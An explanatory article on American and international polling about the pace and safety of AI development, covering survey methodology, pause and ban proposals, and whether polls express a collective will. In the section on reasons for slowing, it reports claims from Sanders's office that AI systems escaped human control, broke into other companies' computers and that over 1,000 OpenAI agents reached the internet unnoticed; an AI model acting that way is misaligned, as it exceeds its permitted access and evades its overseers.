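# Public opinion on the pace and safety of AI development, and who can represent a collective view

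## How opinion polls work and why they are cited in the debate over AI

Pollsters ask a few hundred or a few thousand people about artificial intelligence (AI) and use the answers to estimate what a whole population thinks. American pollsters now regularly ask whether AI is developing too fast, and "too fast" is usually the most common answer. Politicians, campaign groups and companies cite the results as evidence of what the public wants, and some treat them as a decision the public has made.

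Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator from Vermont, cited such figures on X in May 2026. "Maybe, just maybe, it's time Congress listened to the American people," he wrote. According to BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated*, he cited Semafor and Gallup surveys in which 70% of Americans said AI is moving too fast and 97% wanted AI safety regulated, and said 77% think entire industries will disappear.

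The figures are real, but they support less than the post suggests. The 70% probably comes from a brief by the news site Semafor, which attributed it to "polls" without naming any. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) credits "over 70%" to the polling firm YouGov's survey for The Economist, and YouGov (2026) gives the figure as 71%. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports Gallup's 97% as the share who agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules of some kind. When Gallup asked who should write them, 54% chose the US government, 53% chose companies working together and 16% chose each company for itself. Someone who wants the industry to regulate itself would therefore also count toward the 97%. The 77% matches the share in Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) who said they were "concerned"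 about AI eliminating industries faster than new ones appear, which doesn't mean they expect it to happen.

Whether a figure like 70% measures opinion well depends on who answered, how the pollster worded the question and whether respondents already had a view. Even a flawless poll would leave open whether the figure shows a collective decision. Sanders moves from one to the other in his Wall Street Journal op-ed, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, which ScheerPost (2026) dates to a Thursday at the start of April. It begins with poll figures and ends, "The future of AI must be decided by the American people." The poll respondents answered separately, and their answers bound nobody. But voters also mark their ballots separately, and everyone accepts that an election decides something, so the claim that a poll does not needs an argument.

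### Slowing, pausing and banning

The view that AI development is "too fast" is compatible with several quite different policies. One is a slowdown, in which development continues at a lower pace. Staff of the largest AI companies asked the US government for this in an open letter in July 2026. ABC7 New York's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) describes the request as a way to give safety and security measures time to catch up.

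A pause halts the development of more capable AI until a stated condition is met, while a ban has no end date. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September 2026 that combines the two, as described in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office. The bill would pause work on advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, until a new federal regulator is running and has written safety rules. It would also ban superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed people at nearly all mental tasks. The bill extends that term to systems able to subvert a shutdown command. Violations would carry a penalty of up to 20 years in prison.

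Other proposals work differently. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a moratorium on building new data centres, the facilities that house the computers AI runs on, until national safeguards exist. That would limit the supply of computing power, but companies could still train stronger systems on the machines they already have. The 2023 open letter that Sanders quotes in his op-ed called for AI laboratories to pause for at least six months. A respondent who thinks AI is moving too fast could support any of these proposals, or none.

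The main reasons given for slowing AI development are loss of control, misuse and job losses. Sanders's office says OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta admitted in 2026 that their systems had escaped human control and broken into other companies' computers. It says that in one case more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice. Some heads of AI companies share the worry about control. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, telling the United Nations in September that AI, managed poorly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". On misuse, Sanders's office says people have already used AI to create new viruses, and warns that the same ability could be used to make biological weapons. The argument about jobs is that AI could displace tens of millions of workers before anyone has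 arranged another way for them to earn a living. All three arguments assume that safeguards take longer to build than the systems they are meant to contain.

Opponents of a pause respond that delay also harms people. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues that technology which raises productivity has broadly raised living standards. It questions how a country could make life more affordable without higher productivity, which eliminates some jobs but also lowers prices. On this view, a pause would delay the gains for everyone, and it would be better to help displaced workers find new jobs.

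The other main objection concerns China. Senator John Fetterman called the data centre moratorium "China First", and Senator Mark Warner called it "idiocy" and warned that it would let Beijing pull ahead. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues more carefully that Washington would have to accept a freeze without being able to confirm that Beijing was honouring it, and Beijing would have to stop while American firms held the lead. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks such a deal could be harder to negotiate than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. Supporters of the September bill can reply that it would commit the United States to seeking international agreements, but the strength of that reply depends on how well compliance can be checked. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech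 industry* (2026) reported that the industry is split as well. Survey respondents are also split, in a sense, as 79% in the survey that produced the 97% figure said it is important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

### From a sample to a percentage

A pollster cannot question every adult in a country and so questions a sample. The theory is simplest when the sample is chosen at random, because the pollster can then calculate how much its percentages are likely to differ from the population's. Fox News (2026), for example, drew 1,002 registered voters at random from a national voter file and reached them by telephone or text message. A probability panel is a group of people recruited at random from the population to answer many surveys. One example is AmeriSpeak, which the research organisation NORC runs at the University of Chicago.

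An opt-in panel is a standing group of volunteers, usually online and usually paid. YouGov ends the page on its AI poll by inviting readers to sign up and "get paid to share your thoughts". Pollsters cannot know what chance a given adult had of joining, so they have to make the volunteers resemble the population by other means, such as matching. For a University of Massachusetts Lowell survey, YouGov interviewed 1,092 people and used matching to select 1,000 of them (Cluverius and Castro Cornejo, 2026, *National Survey of American Adults*).

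Nearly every pollster then weights the responses, because some kinds of people answer surveys more readily than others. Suppose people without a degree make up 60% of adults but only 40% of a sample. The pollster counts each of them as 1.5 people and each graduate as two thirds of a person. If 70% of the non-graduates and 50% of the graduates say AI is moving too fast, the raw result is 58% and the weighted result is 62%. The correction works only if the non-graduates who answered think like those who didn't. Weights can also vary widely between respondents. CBS News/YouGov (2026) weighted 2,064 adults by gender, age, race, education and 2024 presidential vote, and the weights ran from 0.1 to 5.0, so the respondent with the largest weight counted fifty times as much as the one with the smallest.

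The margin of error describes the play of chance in picking the sample. For a simple random sample, in which every adult has the same chance of selection and nobody needs a weight, the formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of people. The figure 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%: if the pollster drew such samples over and over, about 95 in every 100 would land within the margin of the true share. Pollsters usually quote the margin for p = 0.5, where it is widest.

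*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre that the Associated Press news agency runs with NORC. For a sample of that size, the formula gives a margin of error of 2.1 percentage points, but AP-NORC reports 2.9. The difference comes from the design effect, the factor by which a survey's weights and other departures from simple random sampling increase the variance of its results. The margin grows with the square root of the variance, so the design effect is the square of the ratio between the two margins, (2.9 / 2.12)², or about 1.9. The 2,140 interviews therefore give about as precise an estimate as 1,140 from a simple random sample. In the survey, 64% said that AI is developing too quickly, so the share of all adults who think so is probably between 61% and 67%.

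Most of a design effect usually comes from the weights. When the weights average 1, the design effect is approximately 1 plus the square of their standard deviation. CBS News/YouGov give the standard deviation as 0.8, which makes the design effect 1.64 and the margin of error about 2.8 points, close to the 2.7 they publish. Some pollsters leave the design effect out of their margins. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reports a margin of 2.2 points for a weighted survey of 2,000 adults, the same as for a simple random sample of that size. Its poll looks more precise than AP-NORC's even though it had fewer respondents.

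A poll's margin of error is larger for subgroups than for the full sample. For a March 2026 survey of 1,150 adults, AP-NORC (2026) reports margins of 4.0 percentage points overall, 5.9 for Democrats, 6.7 for Republicans and 8.8 for independents. The margin for a difference between two groups is larger still, because it is the square root of the sum of the two groups' squared margins. In that survey, a difference of less than about nine points between Democrats and Republicans could be due to chance.

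The margin of error leaves out several sources of error. People who refuse to take part may differ from those who agree in ways that weighting doesn't correct. Opt-in panels aren't drawn at random, so their published margins hold only if matching and weighting adequately substitute for a random draw. Fox News notes in its methodology that the wording and order of questions can also influence results. The margin also doesn't show how much thought respondents had given to AI before answering. Interviewing more people would shrink the margin without reducing any of these problems.

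### Who pays for polls

News organisations, including The Economist, CBS News and Fox News, pay for many of the polls on AI and get a story from the results. Universities run others, partly for research and partly for publicity. Sanders's op-ed opens with one of these, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, tracks views of AI in repeated surveys and includes design effects in its margins of error. AP-NORC falls between the two types. Gallup ran the survey with the 97% figure in partnership with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit concerned with American technological competition, which may be why the questionnaire covers the race with other countries at length.

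Campaign groups commission polls to influence a debate, and they announce the results with the same aim. Demand Progress' *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025) presented the group's own survey of voters under a line accusing Senator Ted Cruz and "Big Tech" of not listening to Americans. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) compiled other people's polls, including the 97% result, in a memo. Within days of Sanders and Casar announcing their bill, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress had asked more than 1,300 likely voters about it, and Common Dreams reported that over two thirds agreed with it. Companies also commission surveys to learn about customers or to influence regulators.

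A sponsor with a stake in the result can still run an honest poll, but it chooses the questions and decides whether to publish, so readers see only the polls that somebody chose to release. Blue Rose Research, for example, ended its slides with measurements of which AI-themed videos raise support for Democrats, and ITIF, a think tank with its own position to defend, concluded that the whole document was party messaging. Some of ITIF's criticism holds up. One question made respondents choose between helping workers who lose their jobs and letting technology companies profit while eliminating jobs, and few people seem likely to pick the second. ITIF's charge that Blue Rose buried its most balanced finding, an almost even split between optimists and pessimists about AI, is weaker, because the firm printed that result under a heading that begins "Americans aren't wholly anti-AI".

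### The pulse of democracy

Blue Rose wrote that "the mandate from voters is clear", and *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) covered a survey in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast. The habit of treating polls as the voice of the public goes back to George Gallup, the American pollster who founded the firm Gallup. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* collected more than two million postal ballots and predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would lose the presidential election. Gallup used a far smaller sample, chosen to resemble the electorate, and correctly predicted that Roosevelt would win. Such polling assumes that a small group resembling the population contains the population's opinion in miniature, which *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) calls the microcosm hypothesis.

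In *The Pulse of Democracy* (1940), written with Saul Forbes Rae, Gallup argued that polls could measure the people's will on single issues between elections, when lobbies and newspapers otherwise claimed to know it. Sanders's post similarly contrasts the public with "the billionaires". The political theorist Bernard Manin, whom Revel and Pénigaud quote, saw Gallup's argument as a revival of the ideal of direct democracy, in which polls would reveal what people want "without any adulterating mediation".

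Revel and Pénigaud note that sociologists who criticise polls regard public opinion as partly a product of surveys, which require answers to questions that respondents did not choose and add informed and uninformed replies together. Gallup's early critics also objected on political grounds. The political scientist Lindsay Rogers held that representatives should deliberate and lead, and that poll results were no guide for them. The sociologist Herbert Blumer argued in 1948 that opinion takes effect through organised groups that argue with one another and have unequal influence, so pollsters who count isolated individuals equally are measuring something else.

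Gallup had a good answer to part of this. Lobbyists and editors also claim to speak for the public, usually on worse evidence, and a poll can show that they are wrong about how many people agree with them. The answer is weaker against Blumer, because millions of people can hold the same view without having decided anything together.

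## What Americans say about the speed of AI development

Polls on AI measure three distinct opinions, which people who cite the polls often treat as one: that AI is developing too fast, that safety matters more than speed, and that development should stop. Someone may think AI is moving too fast but oppose a halt, or may have no complaint about the pace but want safety rules even if they slow companies down. In polls from 2025 and 2026, about two thirds of Americans said AI was moving too fast, and roughly eight in ten put safety before speed. Support for a halt ranged from 30% to more than two thirds, depending largely on the other answers respondents could choose.

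### Verdicts on the pace

Pollsters word the pace question in different ways. For The Economist, YouGov (2026) asked, "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" and offered three answers: too fast, at the right pace or too slowly. Three weeks later, YouGov (2026) put a similar question to a new sample. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a version that also let people say they were not sure. AP-NORC asked about AI technology in the United States, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) gives the poll's full results. Fox News (2026) asked registered voters about the use of AI, not its development. A voter could think that employers and schools are adopting AI too quickly without objecting to research on better systems.

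| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Respondents | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | about 60% | about 30% | 6% |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 5,119 adults | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May | 1,549 adult citizens | 71% | 27% | 2% |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 1,604 adult citizens | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| AP-NORC, in Fortune | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | 64% | 27% | 8% |

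A majority said "too fast" in every row. The shares range from 60% to 71%, partly because the polls treat people without a view differently. In Pew's poll, 16% said they were not sure. Excluding them, 75% said "too quickly", which is higher than the published total in either YouGov poll.

In March 2026, 51% of adults told Quinnipiac University that AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% said about as fast and 8% said not as fast. These answers don't show whether people approve of the pace, because the 51% would include anyone who was pleased by the faster progress.

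### Safety against speed

In 2025, Gallup asked Americans to choose between safety rules and faster AI development, in the same survey that produced the 97% figure Sanders cited. Vigers and Lall report that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities develop more slowly, 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind. The question also combined safety with data security, so someone who cares only about leaked medical records would be counted in the 80%.

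Other pollsters found majorities of about the same size. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports that 77% in the 2025 Axios Harris poll said businesses should get AI right even if progress is slower, while 23% favoured rapid advances. In a Fox News poll reported in Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025), 8 in 10 registered voters preferred a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred moving rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed.

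These majorities are larger than the share who say AI is moving too fast. If Gallup's 80% and AP-NORC's 64% came from the same sample, at least 16% of adults would accept slower development for the sake of safety but not think AI is moving too fast. This estimate is rough because the surveys were about a year apart, but it suggests that support for safety rules extends well beyond people who are unhappy with the pace.

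As opponents of slower development can point out, the 80% result doesn't show how much Americans would give up for safety. "More slowly" could mean a delay of a month or of ten years, and respondents didn't have to weigh a safer chatbot against a later cancer drug. But this doesn't explain why so few people chose speed when Gallup offered both speed and safety as options and stated a drawback of each.

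AP-NORC asked people to rate the importance of several goals for the government, one at a time. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important to ensure that AI stays under human control, Fortune reports, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. About half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Respondents could have rated every goal as very important, so the gap of about 30 points between human control and innovation did not come from having to choose between them.

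### Support for a halt

When polls offer both options, more Americans choose slowing AI development than stopping it. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University gave adults four options and asked which came closest to their view of what AI companies in the United States should do. 47% chose slowing down, and 30% chose stopping work on powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or had no opinion. The stop option was a pause rather than a ban, and its condition was fairly mild because it required an evaluation, not proof of safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly reported from the network's own September poll that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

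Support for a pause looks much higher when pollsters ask about it by itself. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the Future of Life Institute's survey, for which the firm interviewed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents first read descriptions of "expert-level" AI, which matches skilled professionals across a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman" AI, which corresponds to superintelligence. The descriptions named companies working on such systems and said that supporters promised benefits while critics warned of risks. Respondents then rated several approaches to development, each on a scale from strong support to strong opposition. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until there is proof of safety, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development.

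Question format probably explains much of the gap between 30% and two thirds. Quinnipiac's respondents had to pick one option, while Bryson Gillette's could support as many as they liked, and presumably some people whose first choice is a slowdown would also accept a pause. The 30% is therefore the better estimate of how many people want a halt most, and the two thirds of how many would accept one. A campaigner can fairly cite the larger figure to argue that a pause would meet little public resistance, but it doesn't show that most people are asking for one. An opponent who cites the 30% should also mention the 47% who chose slowing down, because fewer than a quarter of adults chose anything other than slowing or stopping.

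Regulation was more popular than a pause in development even in the Future of Life Institute's survey. The three most popular approaches were heavily regulated development, regulation like that of pharmaceuticals, and regulation like that of software.

In the same survey, 64% said either that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI or that developers should first confirm they can control it and make it safe. This figure is easy to mistake for support for the pause, but it includes the 30% who answered "never", which amounts to support for a ban. Another 16% were content with normal business processes or with development as fast as possible. The cautious share for expert-level AI was 56%, so more people wanted restrictions on superhuman AI than on expert-level AI.

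Advocacy groups have found even higher numbers. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters whether they agreed or disagreed with statements about control. *The AI Safety Majority* reports that 82% agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that they can control it. Common Dreams reported two-thirds support for the Sanders and Casar bill, but that figure is harder to interpret because respondents gave one answer on the whole package, not separate answers on the pause and the ban.

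### How opinion has changed

The share answering "too fast" fell from 71% to 65% between YouGov's two polls in the spring of 2026, but the questions were only similar, so the change in wording could explain the drop. The published shares in the second poll add up to 88%, so about 12% must have given another answer, such as "not sure". Three organisations have repeated questions in the same words, so their results are safer to compare, but those questions are about harm, regulation and jobs, not pace.

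The largest shift was in Quinnipiac University's polls, where the share of adults who expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. It was 53% in September. Between the first two polls, the share expecting more good fell four points to 34%, while the share with no opinion fell seven points. The 11-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance, since the margin of error for the change is about 4.5 points if the 2025 poll had the same design effect as the March 2026 poll.

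The share of Americans who thought AI would reduce job opportunities also rose, from 56% to 70% over the same eleven months. In the trend tables of the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share who said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI was nearly unchanged, at 47% in 2025 and 45% in 2026.

Part of this rise may be a return to an earlier level. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on research with Bentley University, the share of Americans who say AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. These percentages are lower than Quinnipiac's because Gallup also offers a middle answer, equal amounts of harm and good, which 52% chose in 2026. Quinnipiac's series starts in 2025, after Gallup's figure had fallen, so it can't show whether Americans were as wary in 2023 as in 2026.

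General views of AI seem to have moved little during 2026. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares a survey from February and March with one from June and July. The share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, and the share expecting a negative effect on the country over ten years went from 42% to 39%. Either change could be due to chance. But opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. Most respondents answered both surveys, and the increase was just as large among those 1,241 people, so a change in who answered can't explain it.

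### Party, age, sex and experience with AI

Majorities in both parties say AI is moving too fast, but the gap between them varies across polls. In YouGov's poll of early May, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said so, a gap of nine points. Three weeks later the gap was five points, with independents lower than either party at 59%. Labow reports a gap of 22 points in September (76% and 54%). Some Republicans may have followed President Trump, who has argued against slowing down. But the pollsters used different panels and questions, so the gap may not really have widened.

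The parties are closer on safety rules. In Gallup's trade-off question, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted to keep the rules. The parties disagree more about the government's record. In Annenberg's summer survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

Poll findings on age are inconsistent. In YouGov's early May poll, 79% of people aged 65 and over said AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% of those under 30, and Fox News also found that the oldest voters were more likely to say this. But Fortune reports that in AP-NORC's September poll, people under 30 expressed more concern than those aged 60 or older. Young adults are usually more pessimistic about AI's effects. Pew Research Center found that 48% of people under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those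 aged 50 and over. In Gallup's series, the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who see more harm than good from AI rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

Expectations about jobs may be one reason. In March 2026, 81% of the youngest adults in the Quinnipiac University poll, those born between 1997 and 2008, expected AI to reduce job opportunities, compared with 57% of the oldest. Still, YouGov found that more adults under 45 expected AI to affect their own lives for the better (45%) than for the worse (32%).

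Women are more worried about AI than men are. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 44% of women and 32% of men were "very concerned" about it, and Fox News found that women were more likely to say its use is spreading too fast. In Bryson Gillette's survey, an immediate pause was among the three approaches women supported most, while men's top three were all kinds of regulation. Men made up about two thirds of the people content to see superhuman AI developed under current conditions.

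People who use AI a lot expect less harm from it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. Using AI may reassure people, or people who dislike it may avoid it, and this kind of survey can't show which. Neither explanation easily fits under-30s, who use AI more than people over 65 but expect more harm from it. Even among heavy users, 63% said the government had done too little on safeguards.

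People who know more about AI seem to worry more about it. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 50% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Bryson Gillette instead tested whether people knew what AI systems could already do. Among high scorers, 79% considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. Low scorers ranked the immediate pause second among all approaches, but 39% of them also supported unrestricted development, which raises doubts about how firmly they held either view.

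### Which harms people fear

Of the 13 areas Annenberg asked about in two surveys, Americans were most pessimistic about privacy. 69% expected AI to have a negative effect on personal privacy and data security, 61% on children's safety online, 58% on jobs and 51% on the accuracy of news and information. Medical research was the only area in which optimists outnumbered pessimists, by 57% to 16%. Annenberg asked about some areas in spring and others in summer, so small differences in the order mean little. The top concerns were similar in an April 2026 Fox News poll, in which 63% of voters said AI hurts privacy and 56% said it hurts job creation, while only 30% said it hurts their own lives.

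People are also more pessimistic about jobs in the country as a whole than about their own. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% of adults expected fewer job opportunities, but only 30% of employed adults were concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete.

Questions about catastrophe give less consistent results. In September, 73% told Quinnipiac University that they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In the poll that ended on 1 June, YouGov asked whether everyone on Earth would die if anybody built an artificial superintelligence, a claim adapted from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. 22% agreed and 50% disagreed. YouGov's conclusion that most Americans don't see AI as an existential threat goes further than this result supports. A person who thinks superintelligence has a one in ten chance of killing everyone should disagree with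 the statement, but would still have good reason to be very concerned.

More Americans worry about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 52% said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% said they worried more about autonomous AI agents. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm. Respondents to a Future of Life Institute survey distinguished less between dangers. Between 61% and 66% called each of three risks (extinction, loss of control and concentration of power) a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, but they judged each risk separately and did not have to say which was worst.

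These fears make it less clear that a pause is the remedy the public wants. Halting work on more capable systems would directly address the loss of control, but it would do less about privacy, children's safety or the misuse of existing systems, which could also go on replacing workers. Someone who says AI is moving too fast because of job losses may want retraining or limits on layoffs, and a poll only about pace can't distinguish that person from someone who fears extinction.

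### Where the polls agree and where they part

Very few Americans want AI to develop faster. In every poll that asked about the pace, between 1% and 8% said it was too slow, and wherever pollsters made people choose between safety and speed, more than three times as many chose safety. News organisations, universities and campaign groups all found this, from random samples as well as volunteers, so a single pollster or sponsor is unlikely to explain the agreement. People who work in AI are a partial exception. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 52% of them supported unrestricted development, although heavily regulated development had the most support.

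Polls differ on whether Americans want to stop AI development. Quinnipiac and CBS News found more support for slowing it than for stopping it, while the campaign groups found large majorities for a pause or for conditions that would amount to one. Those majorities show that many people would accept a halt, but there is little evidence that most Americans prefer a halt to a slowdown, and the responses to Quinnipiac's four-option question are evidence against it.

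## What people in other countries say, and whether there is a world opinion

Unlike the American polls, the big international surveys seldom ask about the pace of AI development. They mostly ask whether AI needs rules, who should write them, and whether people feel hopeful or worried. Most people in most countries polled want AI regulated, but that doesn't show how many of them want its development to slow down. A single percentage for "the world" also depends heavily on which countries a pollster includes and how the pollster combines their results.

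### An experiment in seven countries

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026), the political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg studied what people want from AI regulation. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents chose between invented proposals whose features varied at random, to estimate how much each feature mattered.

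Every respondent compared nine pairs of proposals, three each for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation. Either governments or technology firms would write the rules, which would apply nationally or internationally. One pair might set a government's national rules for safety against technology firms' international rules for innovation. Someone who picks the first may care about safety, trust governments or dislike international bodies, and we can't tell which from a single choice. But because a computer assigned the features at random, the safety and innovation proposals were alike on average in everything else. If respondents chose safety proposals more often over some 128,000 comparisons, they must have done so because of the proposals' purpose.

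Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety more often than the alternatives, by 12 percentage points. That gap was about four times the one favouring governments over firms, or international over national rules. It understates the preference for safety, because both proposals had the same purpose in three out of seven pairs. Where the purposes differed, the results imply that respondents chose safety about 61% of the time. The figure for the United States alone is about 65%, well below the 80% of Americans who chose safety rules when Gallup asked them a direct trade-off question. Gallup's respondents had only that trade-off to consider, while respondents in this survey could choose a proposal because of its other features.

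Some respondents weren't reading closely. The proposal shown first won 56% of the time, whatever was in it, and 39% of respondents failed an attention check that told them to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok" in a list of news sources. This inattention doesn't explain the preference for safety, since safety proposals came first as often as second, and the preference was slightly stronger among people who passed the check.

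The experiment is weaker evidence about support for slowing down than the word "innovation" might suggest. It covered uses of AI in three areas, not the development of advanced AI, and a respondent could choose safety all nine times without wanting companies to work more slowly. Respondents also could not choose to have no new rules. When they rated each proposal from 1 to 7, safety proposals scored only 0.2 points higher than innovation proposals. Both kinds scored above the midpoint, so many people seem to have liked both but preferred one.

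### Where the seven countries differ

The table gives the three gaps by country, in percentage points. A minus sign means that respondents leaned the other way.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Governments over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22 | 5 | 3 |
| Germany | 21 | 6 | 4 |
| United States | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| South Africa | 14 | −3 | 7 |
| Brazil | 9 | −3 | 5 |
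| India | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| China | 1 | 10 | −4 |

Lundgren and Tallberg's claim that citizens in all seven countries prefer safety is too strong for China. The Chinese result has a p-value of 0.072, which means that if people in China had no preference, a gap at least that large would still appear about 7% of the time. Researchers usually want less than 5%. In the paper's supplement, the result for India also narrowly misses that threshold.

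The Chinese estimate is precise enough to make a gap of more than about three points unlikely, which is good evidence that any preference for safety there is tiny or absent. The Indian estimate is less precise, and the gap could plausibly be anything from zero to six points. Only 5% of the Indian respondents had little schooling, so the pollster gave some people a weight of more than 17. An approximation based on the spread of the weights gives a design effect of about 6.7, so for a simple percentage the 2,060 Indian interviews are about as precise as 300 from a simple random sample. Without the weights, the preference for safety is statistically significant in both countries.

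One explanation in the study is that people in China and India want growth from technology because both countries have large AI industries and are at an earlier stage of economic development. The industries can't be the main reason, since the United States has one too and its gap is 17 points. China had the highest average of the seven countries on whether AI requires regulation, 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, and India had the lowest, 4.8. Chinese respondents seem to want the state to regulate AI, but not mainly for safety.

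Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom favoured international rules on AI, Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. The overall result in favour of international rules therefore comes from five countries that could not make an international pause work without China and the United States.

People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or expected it to affect them badly, preferred safety more strongly. Left-right ideology made little difference. The gap was 8.5 points smaller among respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs than among those with none of the three. Officials and executives who negotiate over AI mostly come from the first group, so their sense of the right balance may not match everyone else's.

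Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the way major powers govern AI doesn't match what citizens want. Their model predicts that respondents would choose international safety rules written by governments 59% of the time, and national innovation rules written by firms 41% of the time. They liken the first to the European Union's approach and the second to the American one. Respondents' preference for safety supports part of this conclusion. But three either-or features describe any country's policy only crudely, and American respondents didn't mind whether rules were national or international.

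### Surveys about rules and regulators

Google paid for a survey in which Ipsos (2026) asked roughly 21,000 people in 21 countries whether they would rather advance science through AI innovation or protect industries through AI regulation, and 58% chose innovation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows a range from 46% to 71% across the countries. This result is compatible with the conjoint experiment's, although the two appear to conflict. The survey question tied innovation to science and medicine and set it against protecting industries, while the experiment set it against people's safety. Someone could want strict safety rules and still think a new drug matters more than protecting the taxi industry, so the 58% is not evidence that people put innovation before safety.

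The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that 70% thought AI regulation was required. Only 43% thought their country's existing laws were sufficient, but neither figure shows what further rules people want.

People also disagree about whom to trust to regulate AI. In Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, based on surveys in 25 countries in the first half of 2025, 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 22% of Greeks. Americans were almost evenly divided. Across the countries surveyed, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to do it, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. People who want AI regulated may therefore oppose a proposal that gives control over everyone's AI to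 a government or body they don't trust.

### Surveys about hopes and fears

Other questions in the same surveys measure only how people feel about AI. Across the countries Pew Research Center surveyed, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited. About half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were mainly concerned, compared with 16% in South Korea. In Ipsos' AI Monitor, which covered 30 countries in 2025, 59% said that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks and 52% said that such products make them nervous, so many people evidently hold both views. Both shares had risen since 2024, according to Stanford HAI.

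The British research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. GZERO Media (2026) reports that just over a third placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Respondents in the United States and Canada were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society, while those in Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil were the most hopeful.

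Brazil is among the most worried countries in one survey and among the most hopeful in another. Pew asked about AI in daily life and Public First about society as a whole, and the surveys may also have reached different kinds of Brazilians. Either way, a ranking of countries by optimism can change from one survey to another. Wealth doesn't fully explain the differences between countries, since South Korea is rich but has Pew's lowest share of mainly concerned people.

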